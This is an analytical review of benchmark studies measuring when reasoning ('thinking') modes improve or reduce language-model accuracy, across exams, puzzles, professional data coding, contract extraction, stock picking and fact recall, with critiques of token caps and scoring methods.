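Zeng and colleagues found the largest accuracy gap between two closely related models. In 2026, they tested the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 on eight benchmarks, one of which uses scheduling and ordering puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
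| AIME 2025 | 10.0%, 2,008 tokens | 96.4%, 8,450 tokens | 86.4 |
| LSAT puzzles | 23.9%, 1,901 tokens | 96.1%, 3,794 tokens | 72.2 |
| AMC mathematics | 37.3%, 1,746 tokens | 98.8%, 4,967 tokens | 61.5 |
| GPQA | 30.8%, 1,850 tokens | 91.2%, 5,951 tokens | 60.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 25.8%, 1,723 tokens | 65.3%, 5,615 tokens | 39.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4%, 1,252 tokens | 86.8%, 2,707 tokens | 19.4 |
| MATH-500 | 58.6%, 1,075 tokens | 76.6%, 2,208 tokens | 18.0 |
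| MMLU | 84.3%, 929 tokens | 92.8%, 1,393 tokens | 8.5 |

LSAT puzzles have five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The model did barely better than that, even though it is capable and wrote 1,900 tokens about each puzzle. It probably often reached its token limit before giving an answer.

Zeng and colleagues told the closed models to think for at most 2,048 tokens. They describe this as a soft instruction in one place and as a cap in another. On AIME, the non-reasoning Grok averaged 2,008 tokens. If 2,048 was a hard cap, nearly every answer must have ended at or near it. The reasoning version wrote four times as much, so it was not held to that limit.

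The results for OpenAI's o1 are the best clue that the token budget left answers unfinished. The model had solved 74% of the 2024 AIME in OpenAI's own test, but here it scored 0% on AIME 2025, using an average of 1,976 tokens, and 0% on the LSAT puzzles, using an average of 1,942. A lack of ability can't explain the zero on the LSAT puzzles, which are multiple-choice, because random guessing would have got about 46 of the 230 right. Gemini 3.1 Pro had also scored far lower under the same budget than it could with a larger one.

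Models rarely answer correctly when they don't finish reasoning. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), one model finished reasoning on 36.7% of the AIME 2025 problems, and it got all of those right and none of the others.

In the Grok table, the gains are generally largest where the non-reasoning version's average came closest to 2,048 tokens. Truncation would produce this pattern, but so would a real effect, since harder questions lead to longer answers and may also benefit more from thinking. Telling the two apart would require rerunning the non-reasoning version with a higher limit. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends choosing limits based on how models actually finish their answers. In its experiments, raising a limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. On another set of 1,319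 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 left more than 99% of the answers unchanged, which suggests 1,024 was enough there.

Some of the scores look wrong for other reasons. AIME has 30 questions, and no whole number out of 30 gives 96.4%. That score matches 27 out of 28, so two questions may be missing from the total. If the model failed both, its score would be 90%. The reasoning version of Grok also did worse on MATH-500 than on AIME, which is much harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 22.1% on MMLU, where the much older GPT-4o got 86.8%. The grading program may have marked correct answers wrong because of their format.

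The 86-point gain on AIME is therefore best read as the difference between a working reasoning model and a baseline that mostly failed to finish. Qwen3-4B, which uses the same weights in both modes, shows a more believable but still large gain: thinking added 24 points across four mathematics benchmarks.

A baseline can also be at a disadvantage because it writes too little. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 7 tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4 with thinking off, because they just stated an answer. A comparison with them measures the benefit of writing any working, rather than what thinking adds to a model that already shows its working.

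### Puzzles that need only school knowledge

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *GENERAL365*, tried to avoid testing specialist knowledge by writing 365 puzzles that require only school knowledge. They also made three variants of each. In one puzzle, five strangers stand in order of age, and the solver must use 15 clues about their clothes, shoes, ages and home regions to find every possible age of one stranger, then multiply those ages together. Each model could write up to its maximum output length, so truncation should matter less than in the Grok test. The grading matched human reviewers' judgments on 99.6% of 1,460 answers.

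Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 26 models, at 62.8%. Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a general-purpose model, scored 48.5% and beat five of the 23 reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini (44.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (39.6%). So a reasoning model isn't always more accurate than a general-purpose one, even on logic puzzles.

But the comparison with each model's closest relative favours thinking every time. Qwen3-Max rose from 48.5% to 57.2%, DeepSeek V3.2 from 37.6% to 54.9%, and LongCat-Flash, from the Chinese company Meituan, from 41.7% to 50.8%. The LongCat versions were released about a month apart, so that pair is less clean. Liu and colleagues also give accuracy by type of challenge, from which the gains in points are:

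| Type of challenge | Qwen3-Max | DeepSeek V3.2 | LongCat-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial and temporal reasoning | +18.2 | +19.0 | +11.7 |
| Implicit information | +11.9 | +22.7 | +11.6 |
| Optimal strategy | +7.5 | +25.8 | +11.7 |
| Branching and enumeration | +9.0 | +15.6 | +9.6 |
| Complex constraints | +7.4 | +16.4 | +8.8 |
| Probability and uncertainty | +5.7 | +18.2 | +6.8 |
| Recursion and backtracking | +8.6 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
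| Semantic interference | −1.5 | +12.1 | +4.2 |

Thinking helped least with semantic interference, where a puzzle contains misleading details or rules that contradict common sense. More surprisingly, it gave below-average gains on recursion and backtracking, where the solver has to try a hypothesis, follow it through and go back if it fails. A long chain of reasoning seems well suited to this, but all three general-purpose models already had their highest scores in this category, perhaps because they work through such puzzles in their visible answers. Almost 70% of the puzzles belong to more than one category, so small differences between rows mean little.

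### Why the size of the gain varies so much

Part of the difference comes from how errors compound over many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve a 10-step problem 90% of the time and a 100-step problem 37% of the time. If checking its work raises its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it will solve the 10-step problem 99% of the time and the 100-step problem 90% of the time, gains of 9 and 54 percentage points.

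*BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems of adjustable length. One is Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, so eight disks need 255. On the same assumptions, a model with 99% accuracy per move would finish the eight-disk puzzle without an error about 8% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 77% of the time. With enough disks even the second model will nearly always fail, so thinking should help most on problems of intermediate length.

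The mix of questions matters for the same reason. The gain from thinking is the share of questions that a model solves only with thinking, minus the share that it solves only without it. Questions that it gets right or wrong in both modes add nothing. Of the 44 tasks in BeyondBench, 29 are in its easy suite, which covers basic operations such as arithmetic, counting and finding a maximum. Strong models may solve many of these in either mode, which would make the average gain small even if thinking helped a lot on the hard tasks. Liu and colleagues discarded puzzles that leading models solved easily, which probably removed many that thinking makes solvable and so reduced the measured gain. For many models, AIME problems seem to be neither too easy nor too hard to show a gain.

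BeyondBench also adjusts the size of its problems to each model's output limit. For a limit of 32,000 tokens, Srivastava and colleagues treat eight disks as the safe maximum, since the moves alone take about 3,060 tokens. This prevents the kind of truncation that probably distorted the Grok comparison. But if a reasoning model has a higher limit and therefore gets longer problems, its advantage will look smaller than it is.

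In BeyondBench's hard suite, which includes Sudoku and other constraint puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2%, against 33.4% for Qwen2.5-72B and 27.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. These are unrelated models, so Gemini's 23-point lead over Qwen, like the gap on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8% and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano by 44.0%. When a task consists of many mechanical steps, letting the model run a program may be better than having it write out every step.

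### Which of these tests are saturated?

Several can no longer separate strong reasoning models:

| Test | High score | Model | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | Near 100% | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | McGinness and Baumgartner |
| MATH-500 | 99.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Zeng and colleagues |
| AMC mathematics | 98.8% | Grok 4.20 | Zeng and colleagues |
| AIME 2025 | 96.4% | Grok 4.20 | Zeng and colleagues |
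| LSAT puzzles | 96.1% | Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5 | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPQA | 93.2% | Grok 4.20 (0309 version) | Zeng and colleagues |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 74.4% | Gemma 4 31B | LLM Stats |
| General365 | 62.8% | Gemini 3 Pro | Liu and colleagues |
| BeyondBench, hard suite | 56.2% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Srivastava and colleagues |
| FormalProofBench | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.5 | *FormalProofBench* |

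The first five are saturated and GPQA is close. On the LSAT puzzles, four models all scored 221 out of 230, so some of the other nine questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. A saturated test can still show a gain from thinking if the model does badly without it, but the maximum score limits how large a gain the test can show.

These four models' scores on the last four tests left room for improvement. The current flagships are newer and probably score higher, so the table doesn't show how much room remains at the end of 2026.

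## Do the gains carry over to professional analysis of documents and data?

The gains carry over to some kinds of professional work, but less evenly than to exams and puzzles. Thinking often helped models weigh several considerations against each other, and it helped some models with calculation. Results for copying the right words out of a contract depended on how the researchers scored the copy. The market was too noisy to show whether thinking helped models pick stocks. Most of these studies compare the same model with thinking on and off. They ask for one answer at a time, unlike the agent tasks in Argo-Bench.

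### Weighing competing considerations

Aid organisations interview people in refugee camps about what they lack, and staff then code each answer by assigning it a category such as food, education or physical safety. One answer may mention several needs, and having to choose the main one makes the job harder than labelling a review as positive or negative. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, tested 46 model configurations on 150 synthetic interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the interviews to the researchers' specifications, because reusing refugees' real answers would have required their consent. Two experienced coders chose the main need in each interview from nine categories, and a lead researcher settled their disagreements. Each model then coded every interview seven times, using the same codebook.

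The researchers rank the models by a "Relevance Score", which gives partial credit:

Relevance Score = exact matches + 0.5 × other important needs + 0.15 × topics merely mentioned

Turning on thinking raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 79.2% to 92.9%. Its accuracy, the percentage of its codes that were exact matches, rose from 70.7% to 86.2%.

Marston and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how far coders agree after allowing for chance:

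α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The expected disagreement is how often two codes drawn at random from all the codes assigned would differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two human coders disagreed on 5.3% of the interviews and had an alpha of 0.938, which implies an expected disagreement of about 86% (1 − 0.053 ÷ 0.86 = 0.938). Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. If 90% of the interviews were about food, a model that always answered "food" would be right 90% of the time, but its alpha would be about zero. By convention, an alpha of at least 0.80 counts as reliable and one below 0.67 as unreliable. Thinking raised Sonnet 4.5's alpha from 0.651 to 0.838.

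The paper says that thinking consistently added 10 to 15 points to the Relevance Score. Its full results show gains of that size for only five of the eight models that ran both with and without thinking:

| Model | Score without thinking | Best score with thinking | Gain in points | Gain in exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.5% | 92.9% | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 89.2% | 13.8 | 20.9 |
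| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.2% | 92.9% | 13.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | 93.0% | 11.7 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80.4% | 91.0% | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.9% | 92.5% | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.2% | 95.2% | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 93.4% | 2.1 | 3.7 |

The three models that already scored about 90% gained only 2 to 4 points. Choosing the best thinking setting after seeing the results also overstates the gains for some models. GPT-5.4, for example, gained only 0.4 points at its highest effort setting.

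Marston and colleagues say thinking helps models judge which need comes first. The results for Haiku 4.5 fit that explanation, as it chose a secondary need in 29.3% of its codes without thinking and 14.9% with it. But for Sonnet 4.5, this kind of error fell only from 16.6% to 13.4%, while codes with no basis in the interview fell from 11.4% to 0.1%. Some weaker models had coded an interview as "education" merely because it mentioned children, and thinking may prevent such mistakes as well as errors of priority.

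The study gives no token counts or costs for thinking. It comes from the makers of KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that offers AI coding. It covers only English text, and real interviews may be messier than the text it used.

Judging other models' answers also takes weighing up, since one answer can be better written and another more correct. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models as judges on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge that always favoured the first answer would gain nothing by it. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the two modes compare as follows:

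| Type of question | Both modes right | Only thinking right | Only non-thinking right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hard chat | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The net gain is the third column minus the fourth. It is less than a point on ordinary chat but more than 18 points on hard chat, where the differences between answers are subtle. On reasoning questions it is about 15 points, though it is 19 in the paper's separate accuracy table. Both modes generate text partly at random, so some verdicts would change on a rerun in the same mode. That could explain the small difference on ordinary chat but is unlikely to explain the one on hard chat.

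Thinking doesn't make up for a lack of ability. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gained about 19 points on ordinary chat and on reasoning, but it stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, which is worse than random guessing.

Written criteria can help more than thinking. On safety questions, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 84.2% to 87.7%, while a short set of written criteria raised it to 95.3% with thinking off. Under these criteria, for example, the model judging responses to dangerous requests had to prefer a clear, brief refusal that gave away nothing harmful. If an organisation can define a good answer, it may be better to do that before paying for thinking.

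Jayarao and colleagues estimate that thinking multiplied the largest model's total computation by only 1.5 to 2.5. Most of the computation goes into reading the question and the two answers, which takes the same amount with or without thinking. The computation for writing rose by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3, so customers who pay more for output than for input would see their bills rise more than the total computation. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the bill for the reasoning questions would rise almost fivefold, although the computation rises only about 2.5 times.

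### Calculation

*ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 models on 100 multiple-choice questions in actuarial science, the mathematics of insurance and pensions. In one question, the logarithm of X is normally distributed with mean 1.2 and variance 0.09, and the model has to find the mean and variance of the logarithm of Y = 4X². Since ln Y = ln 4 + 2 ln X, the mean is 1.386 + 2.4 = 3.786 and the variance is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. One of the wrong options doubles the variance instead of quadrupling it.

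Six models ran both with and without thinking. Thinking raised scores by about 3.5 points on average and made the test about 2.5 times as expensive. Most of the gain came from Claude Opus 4.6, which rose from 85% to 98% at 4.7 times the cost. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 2 points, and most of the others gained 1 to 4. Without Opus, the average gain would be about 1.6 points. On a test of 100 questions, the smaller changes could easily be chance. The Opus result probably isn't, because thinking corrected at least 13 of the model's 15 errors and introduced at most two new ones.

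The average may understate what thinking adds. The pairs include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 mini, which always think, so their "standard" versions were probably thinking too.

Other design choices may exaggerate the gain. Schmidt began with 200 questions and kept the 100 that the models most often got wrong. If thinking made no difference on the rest, the average gain over all 200 would be about half as large. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and answers with thinking on, and OpenAI's o3 checked them. Where an answer is wrong or debatable, other thinking models may be more likely to agree with it. About 15% of the questions in the generation run still failed o3's check after one repair attempt, and Schmidt kept them in the pool.

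Some cheap models did almost as well as any. GPT-5 mini also scored 98%, for about nine cents in total, and gpt-oss-120b scored 97% for a fraction of a cent. Schmidt concludes that expensive reasoning models add little on multiple-choice questions. But GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b are also reasoning models, although Schmidt doesn't class them as such. Their scores show that a cheap reasoning model can be enough, but they don't show that a model can do without reasoning.

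Schmidt also set 100 calculation questions without answer options. The strongest reasoning models got about 85% right, and strong general-purpose models got about 70%. This gap is larger than the average for the six pairs, as expected if thinking matters more when a model can't eliminate options. But this comparison is between different models, so thinking may not explain the whole gap.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a car-industry benchmark that includes both calculation and judgement. In each of its 1,000 test cases, a car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The models had to estimate how long the fault could last before it became hazardous and rate, among other things, how severe the danger was and how well people could control it. One prompt gave three worked examples, and another added an instruction to write out the reasoning. Because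 some of the models already reason internally, this comparison tests the instruction to show reasoning rather than reasoning itself.

The instruction made the time estimates more accurate for eight of the nine models. But all nine got worse at rating severity and controllability, and they underestimated risk more often. With the instruction, the models classed 41.0% of the cases that called for special safety measures as needing none, compared with 14.9% without it.

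Reasoning does not always help when a model has to weigh several factors. It did not help with these ratings, even though controllability depends on speed, distance, visibility and reaction time together. The ratings also follow engineers' conventions, which a model may learn better from examples than by reasoning from scratch.

### Exact extraction

Before one company buys another, its lawyers search the seller's contracts for clauses that could cause trouble, such as one that lets a customer cancel if the owner changes. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 model configurations on this work, using 4,128 questions about 102 contracts. For each question, the model had to copy out the relevant sentences or reply "no related clause", which was the right answer about 70% of the time.

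The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The first measure is F1, which here comes to

F1 = 2C ÷ (2C + W + M)

C is the number of complete quotations, W is the number of times the model quoted something when there was nothing to find, and M is the number of clauses it missed or quoted only in part. A quotation is complete if it contains all the text that legal annotators had marked, however much else it contains. The second measure is Jaccard similarity, which they calculated only for questions that had a relevant clause:

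Jaccard similarity = words in both texts ÷ words in either text

Suppose the marked clause has 20 different words. A model that copies a paragraph of 60 different words, including those 20, gets full credit under F1 but a Jaccard similarity of 20 ÷ 60 = 0.33. A model that copies 18 of the 20 words and nothing else gets no credit under F1 but a Jaccard similarity of 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90.

These are the results for the Qwen3 models, the only ones that ran in both modes:

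| Model | F1, thinking off → on | Jaccard, off → on | Clauses wrongly reported as absent, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.411 → 0.075 | 0.337 → 0.300 | 21.1% → 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.530 → 0.540 | 0.340 → 0.391 | 24.8% → 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, FP8 | 0.491 → 0.307 | 0.313 → 0.399 | 28.5% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, AWQ | 0.475 → 0.187 | 0.303 → 0.374 | 30.6% → 12.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.473 → 0.387 | 0.400 → 0.421 | 17.4% → 11.7% |

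FP8 and AWQ are compressed copies of the 8B model, so the table covers three models rather than five. With thinking on, F1 fell in four of the five pairs, Jaccard similarity rose in four, and the model missed fewer clauses in all five.

Liu and colleagues suggest that thinking leads models to overcomplicate a simple task and include irrelevant text. But extra text would lower the Jaccard similarity, which mostly rose. More likely, the thinking models found more of the clauses but quoted less of each one.

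The paper's other scores support this. It also reports F2, a version of F1 that puts more weight on recall, the share of existing clauses that the model quoted in full. Together, the two scores determine recall:

recall = 3 ÷ (5/F2 − 2/F1)

For Qwen3 14B, F2 fell from 0.418 to 0.334, so recall fell from about 39% to 31%. The model also wrongly reported a smaller share of clauses as absent. The share for which it quoted something but not the full text therefore rose, from about 44% to 58%. Some of those quotations may come from the wrong part of the contract.

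Whether thinking is worthwhile here depends on how the output will be used. A lawyer who will read the contract anyway may prefer it, because a partial quotation usually points to the right place, while a false "no related clause" hides a risk. There is more reason to leave thinking off when software needs the exact wording. The paper doesn't report what thinking cost, but it puts the cost of running GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, on the whole test at about $50.

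### Noisy outcomes

Stock picks can be judged only by later returns, whereas an expert can grade answers to contract questions. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three inexpensive models score 100 American stocks by expected performance over the next five trading days. The models did this on 241 dates in 2024 with three kinds of information: price and trading data, news articles, and the same articles with company names removed. The researchers simulated a portfolio that bet on the ten highest-ranked stocks and against the ten lowest, and deducted trading costs. They compared low reasoning with the least reasoning each model allowed, which was none for DeepSeek-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna and "minimal" for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

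None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and every 95% interval included zero. The largest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (0.062%) a day, with an interval from −7.2 to +19.6 basis points.

Stock returns are a noisier measure of a model's analysis than exam answers, because a sensible pick can lose money on news that breaks the next day and a careless one can make money. This noise can hide a benefit from thinking. Chen and Wang regarded a gain of 0.25 basis points a day as worth having, but even their least noisy comparison could reliably detect only a gain of about 6.2 basis points, which is 25 times as large and amounts to roughly 16 percentage points a year. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so detecting a gain of 0.25 would take about 600 times as much data, or nearly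 600 years of trading. The study therefore can't show that thinking is useless for picking stocks, and Chen and Wang don't claim that it does.

They do report one case of harm. On 48 of the dates they ran each request three times, and low reasoning reduced DeepSeek's performance by an average of 9.0 basis points a day on the news with names removed (95% interval −16.2 to −1.8). But all three runs used the same market days, so they show only that DeepSeek's choices were consistently worse on those days, which may not hold for others. Over the full year, the estimate for the same comparison was a gain of 1.4 basis points a day.

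At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote only about 92 thinking tokens for each batch of 25 stocks, while DeepSeek averaged about 22,000 across the three thinking levels it ran. The GPT results therefore provide little evidence about long reasoning. Over the whole year, low reasoning added $0.38 to the GPT bill for price data and reduced the bill for ordinary news by $0.28.

Noise also makes the results of *Quant-Arena* (2026) hard to interpret. *Quant-Arena* tested nine models on designing trading strategies, in 38 combinations of model and effort level. Only one combination beat the market, with a return of 18.4% against 17.1%, and one narrow win in 38 attempts could easily be luck.

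Part of the stock task can be checked, because each reply had to list every stock exactly once in a fixed format. The effect of reasoning is much clearer here, and it differs between models. With low reasoning, Gemini's invalid replies on ordinary news fell from 54 to 14 out of 964, while GPT's invalid replies on price data rose from 4 to 14.

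## When does thinking add nothing or lower accuracy?

Thinking adds little when a model already answers correctly without it or when the answer depends on a fact the model never learned. The first case may partly explain the low returns on MMLU-Pro. Thinking also sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. Overthinking means using more thinking tokens than a question needs, which either leaves accuracy unchanged or lowers it. Net losses in accuracy are less common than the attention to overthinking suggests. When researchers run the same model with and without thinking, thinking usually corrects more answers than it makes wrong.

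### How thinking can go wrong

A model may abandon a correct first answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet solve puzzles and used a simulator to check each candidate solution in its thinking. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On somewhat harder puzzles, correct solutions mostly came late, after wrong ones. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes cases in which DeepSeek's R1 reached the right answer, then abandoned it for a longer, incorrect path. It also reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, but this doesn't prove that length causes errors, because models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them.

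Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, measured how often thinking spoils an answer. They gave 6,828 multiple-choice science questions to two small hybrid models in both modes:

| Result | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 85.3% | 62.6% |
| Right only with thinking | 10.9% | 20.5% |
| Right only without thinking | 1.1% | 7.5% |
| Wrong in both modes | 2.7% | 9.5% |

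The researchers took the questions that were answered correctly only without thinking and sorted the errors made with thinking by cause. Common causes were dwelling on a minor detail and applying a rule where it didn't fit. In other cases the reasoning was sound but the final answer didn't match it. Some of the errors may be due to chance.

Evidence is mixed on whether thinking makes models follow instructions less closely. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts and separately scored whether the answers had the right list format. With thinking on, the format score fell by 4 to 12 points for all three closed models and rose by 13 to 38 points for all five open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.6 used the wrong kind of list in 16.2% of its answers with thinking and 7.5% without. The paper suggests that thinking disrupted closed models whose answers were already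 well structured, but Qwen3.5 122B, the open-weight model with the best format score without thinking, still gained 13 points.

There is direct evidence that models can run out of output space, such as the tests where answers hit the token limit. A model that runs out of space can also decline to answer. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the amount of a bond in a court case. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, the summary of its thinking stopped at a plan to look for the figure, and the model replied that it didn't know. With 512 tokens, it finished thinking and gave a confident wrong answer.

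Training probably affects how well a model handles long reasoning chains. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that some training methods produce models that stay coherent over long chains, while others produce models that do better with short ones. It also notes that earlier studies relied on older reasoning models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra computation helps when it produces different, relevant attempts and the system can reliably choose among them, and that length itself does not improve answers.

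### Simple labels

Deciding whether a film review is positive usually takes one quick judgement. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, compared this with two finer kinds of labelling: rating product reviews on a five-point scale and assigning one of 27 emotions to a short text. Seven hybrid models ran with thinking on and off, with anywhere from 0 to 50 worked examples in the prompt. The paper reports each model's F1 score without examples and with the best number of examples. That gives 14 comparisons for each task:

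| Task | Thinking scored higher | Average change, no examples | Average change, best number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels | 9 of 14 | +0.5 points | −0.3 points |
| Product reviews, 5 labels | 6 of 14 | +0.5 points | −3.0 points |
| Emotions, 27 labels | 12 of 14 | +4.3 points | +3.4 points |

Huang and Wang suggest that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing subtle cues, as choosing the main need in a refugee's interview did. On clearly positive film reviews, by contrast, thinking models often focused too much on a small criticism, which sometimes led them to label the review negative.

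Thinking could add little on the film reviews, because every model scored about 95% or more without it. Scores on the product reviews were lower, and the effect of thinking varied widely. Without examples, thinking raised the score of Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, by 12.2 points and lowered that of IBM's smallest Granite model by 10.2. Adding examples often helped more than thinking did. With thinking off, examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 75.7% to 89.0%, a larger gain than thinking gave any model on that task.

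The study's 504 configurations also include a comparison of R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output with the models they were built from. This comparison produced the largest drops in score. Without examples, the reasoning models scored on average 5.9 points lower on film reviews and 7.6 points lower on product reviews. R1 scored 78.0% on film reviews without examples, against 97.9% for DeepSeek-V3. Both scored 99.3% with examples, so R1 could do the task and may only have needed to see what kind of answer the researchers wanted. Retraining also changed more than whether the models think, so these drops are weaker evidence about the effect of thinking than the on/off results are.

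### Letters and characters

Language models process text as tokens rather than letters, so questions about spelling can be harder for them than they look. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open-weight models on tasks such as counting the characters in a string and checking whether it is a palindrome. Only two of the models were tested with thinking both on and off. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made almost no difference on the four easiest tasks, where most of the larger models scored above 90%.

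For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect on 800 palindrome questions depended on whether the prompt contained worked examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| One | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Four | 95.2% | 88.6% |

The accuracy loss with four examples is too large to be chance. The paper's statistics imply that 55 answers were right only with thinking off and 2 only with it on. In nearly all the lost answers, the model rejected a real palindrome. The examples gave answers without working, which may have led the model to check the strings less carefully, but that is only a guess.

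One task was too hard for all eight models, which have at most 32 billion parameters. They had to return the text between two character positions in a document of a few hundred words, something a one-line program does without error. The best model, which used thinking, got 6.75% right when given four examples.

### Misleading documents

In many business uses, the model receives documents along with the question, and some of them may be wrong. *Thinking in a Crowd* tested the effect of such documents by placing short texts before its science questions. In one question, the model has to identify the figure of speech in the remark that nobody goes to a restaurant any more because it is too crowded. The answer is a paradox, but a misleading text defines a paradox as an exaggeration for effect.

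| Text before the question | Qwen3-8B, off → on | Gain in points | Hunyuan-7B, off → on | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% → 96.2% | 9.9 | 70.1% → 83.1% | 13.0 |
| Two helpful texts | 90.6% → 96.9% | 6.3 | 80.7% → 91.6% | 10.9 |
| Two irrelevant texts | 86.2% → 94.9% | 8.7 | 73.0% → 82.5% | 9.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% → 93.0% | 7.3 | 74.4% → 83.3% | 8.9 |
| Two misleading texts | 74.9% → 77.0% | 2.2 | 63.6% → 62.5% | −1.1 |

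Thinking lowered accuracy in only one of the study's 26 comparisons, the last Hunyuan result. Even so, the misleading texts made the models lose more of their correct answers with thinking on. Two of them led Qwen to lose a net 13% of its correct answers with thinking off and 20% with thinking on. Hunyuan lost 9% and 25%, respectively.

A model that reasons carefully from a false definition will reach a false conclusion. But relying on the document helps when the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, for example when a company's expense rules differ from common practice. The result is therefore more a reason to check the documents than to turn thinking off. Adding one helpful text to a misleading one also preserved most of the benefit of thinking.

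Irrelevant details can do more harm as a model thinks for longer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) describes tasks on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer, including simple counting questions with distracting details, predictions from data with misleading features, and logic puzzles with many constraints. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information, while OpenAI's o-series models resisted it but relied too much on familiar ways of framing a problem. The researchers designed the tasks to expose such failures, so the results show that longer thinking can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary work or in newer models.

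### Does switching thinking on help a model recall facts?

It usually does. SimpleQA asks for short facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Zhao, Hooi and Ng gave 800 of its questions to six models with no access to search. They compared thinking off with a modest amount of thinking, generally a few hundred tokens. The models could also decline to answer, so the share of attempted answers that were right is worth calculating separately:

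| Model | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Right among attempted answers, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
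| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

With thinking on, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini's accuracy also rose by almost 10 points, but mostly because it attempted more questions, and its wrong answers rose by 19 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The two Qwen models lost about half a point, which is four or five questions and could easily be chance, but they declined far more of the questions they couldn't answer.

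Thinking helped all six models on FRAMES, a test whose questions combine several facts. For example, to name the Pink Floyd album that came out in the year Picasso died, a model first has to recall the year. The gains ranged from 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 50 for GPT-5, which with thinking off declined to answer three quarters of the questions.

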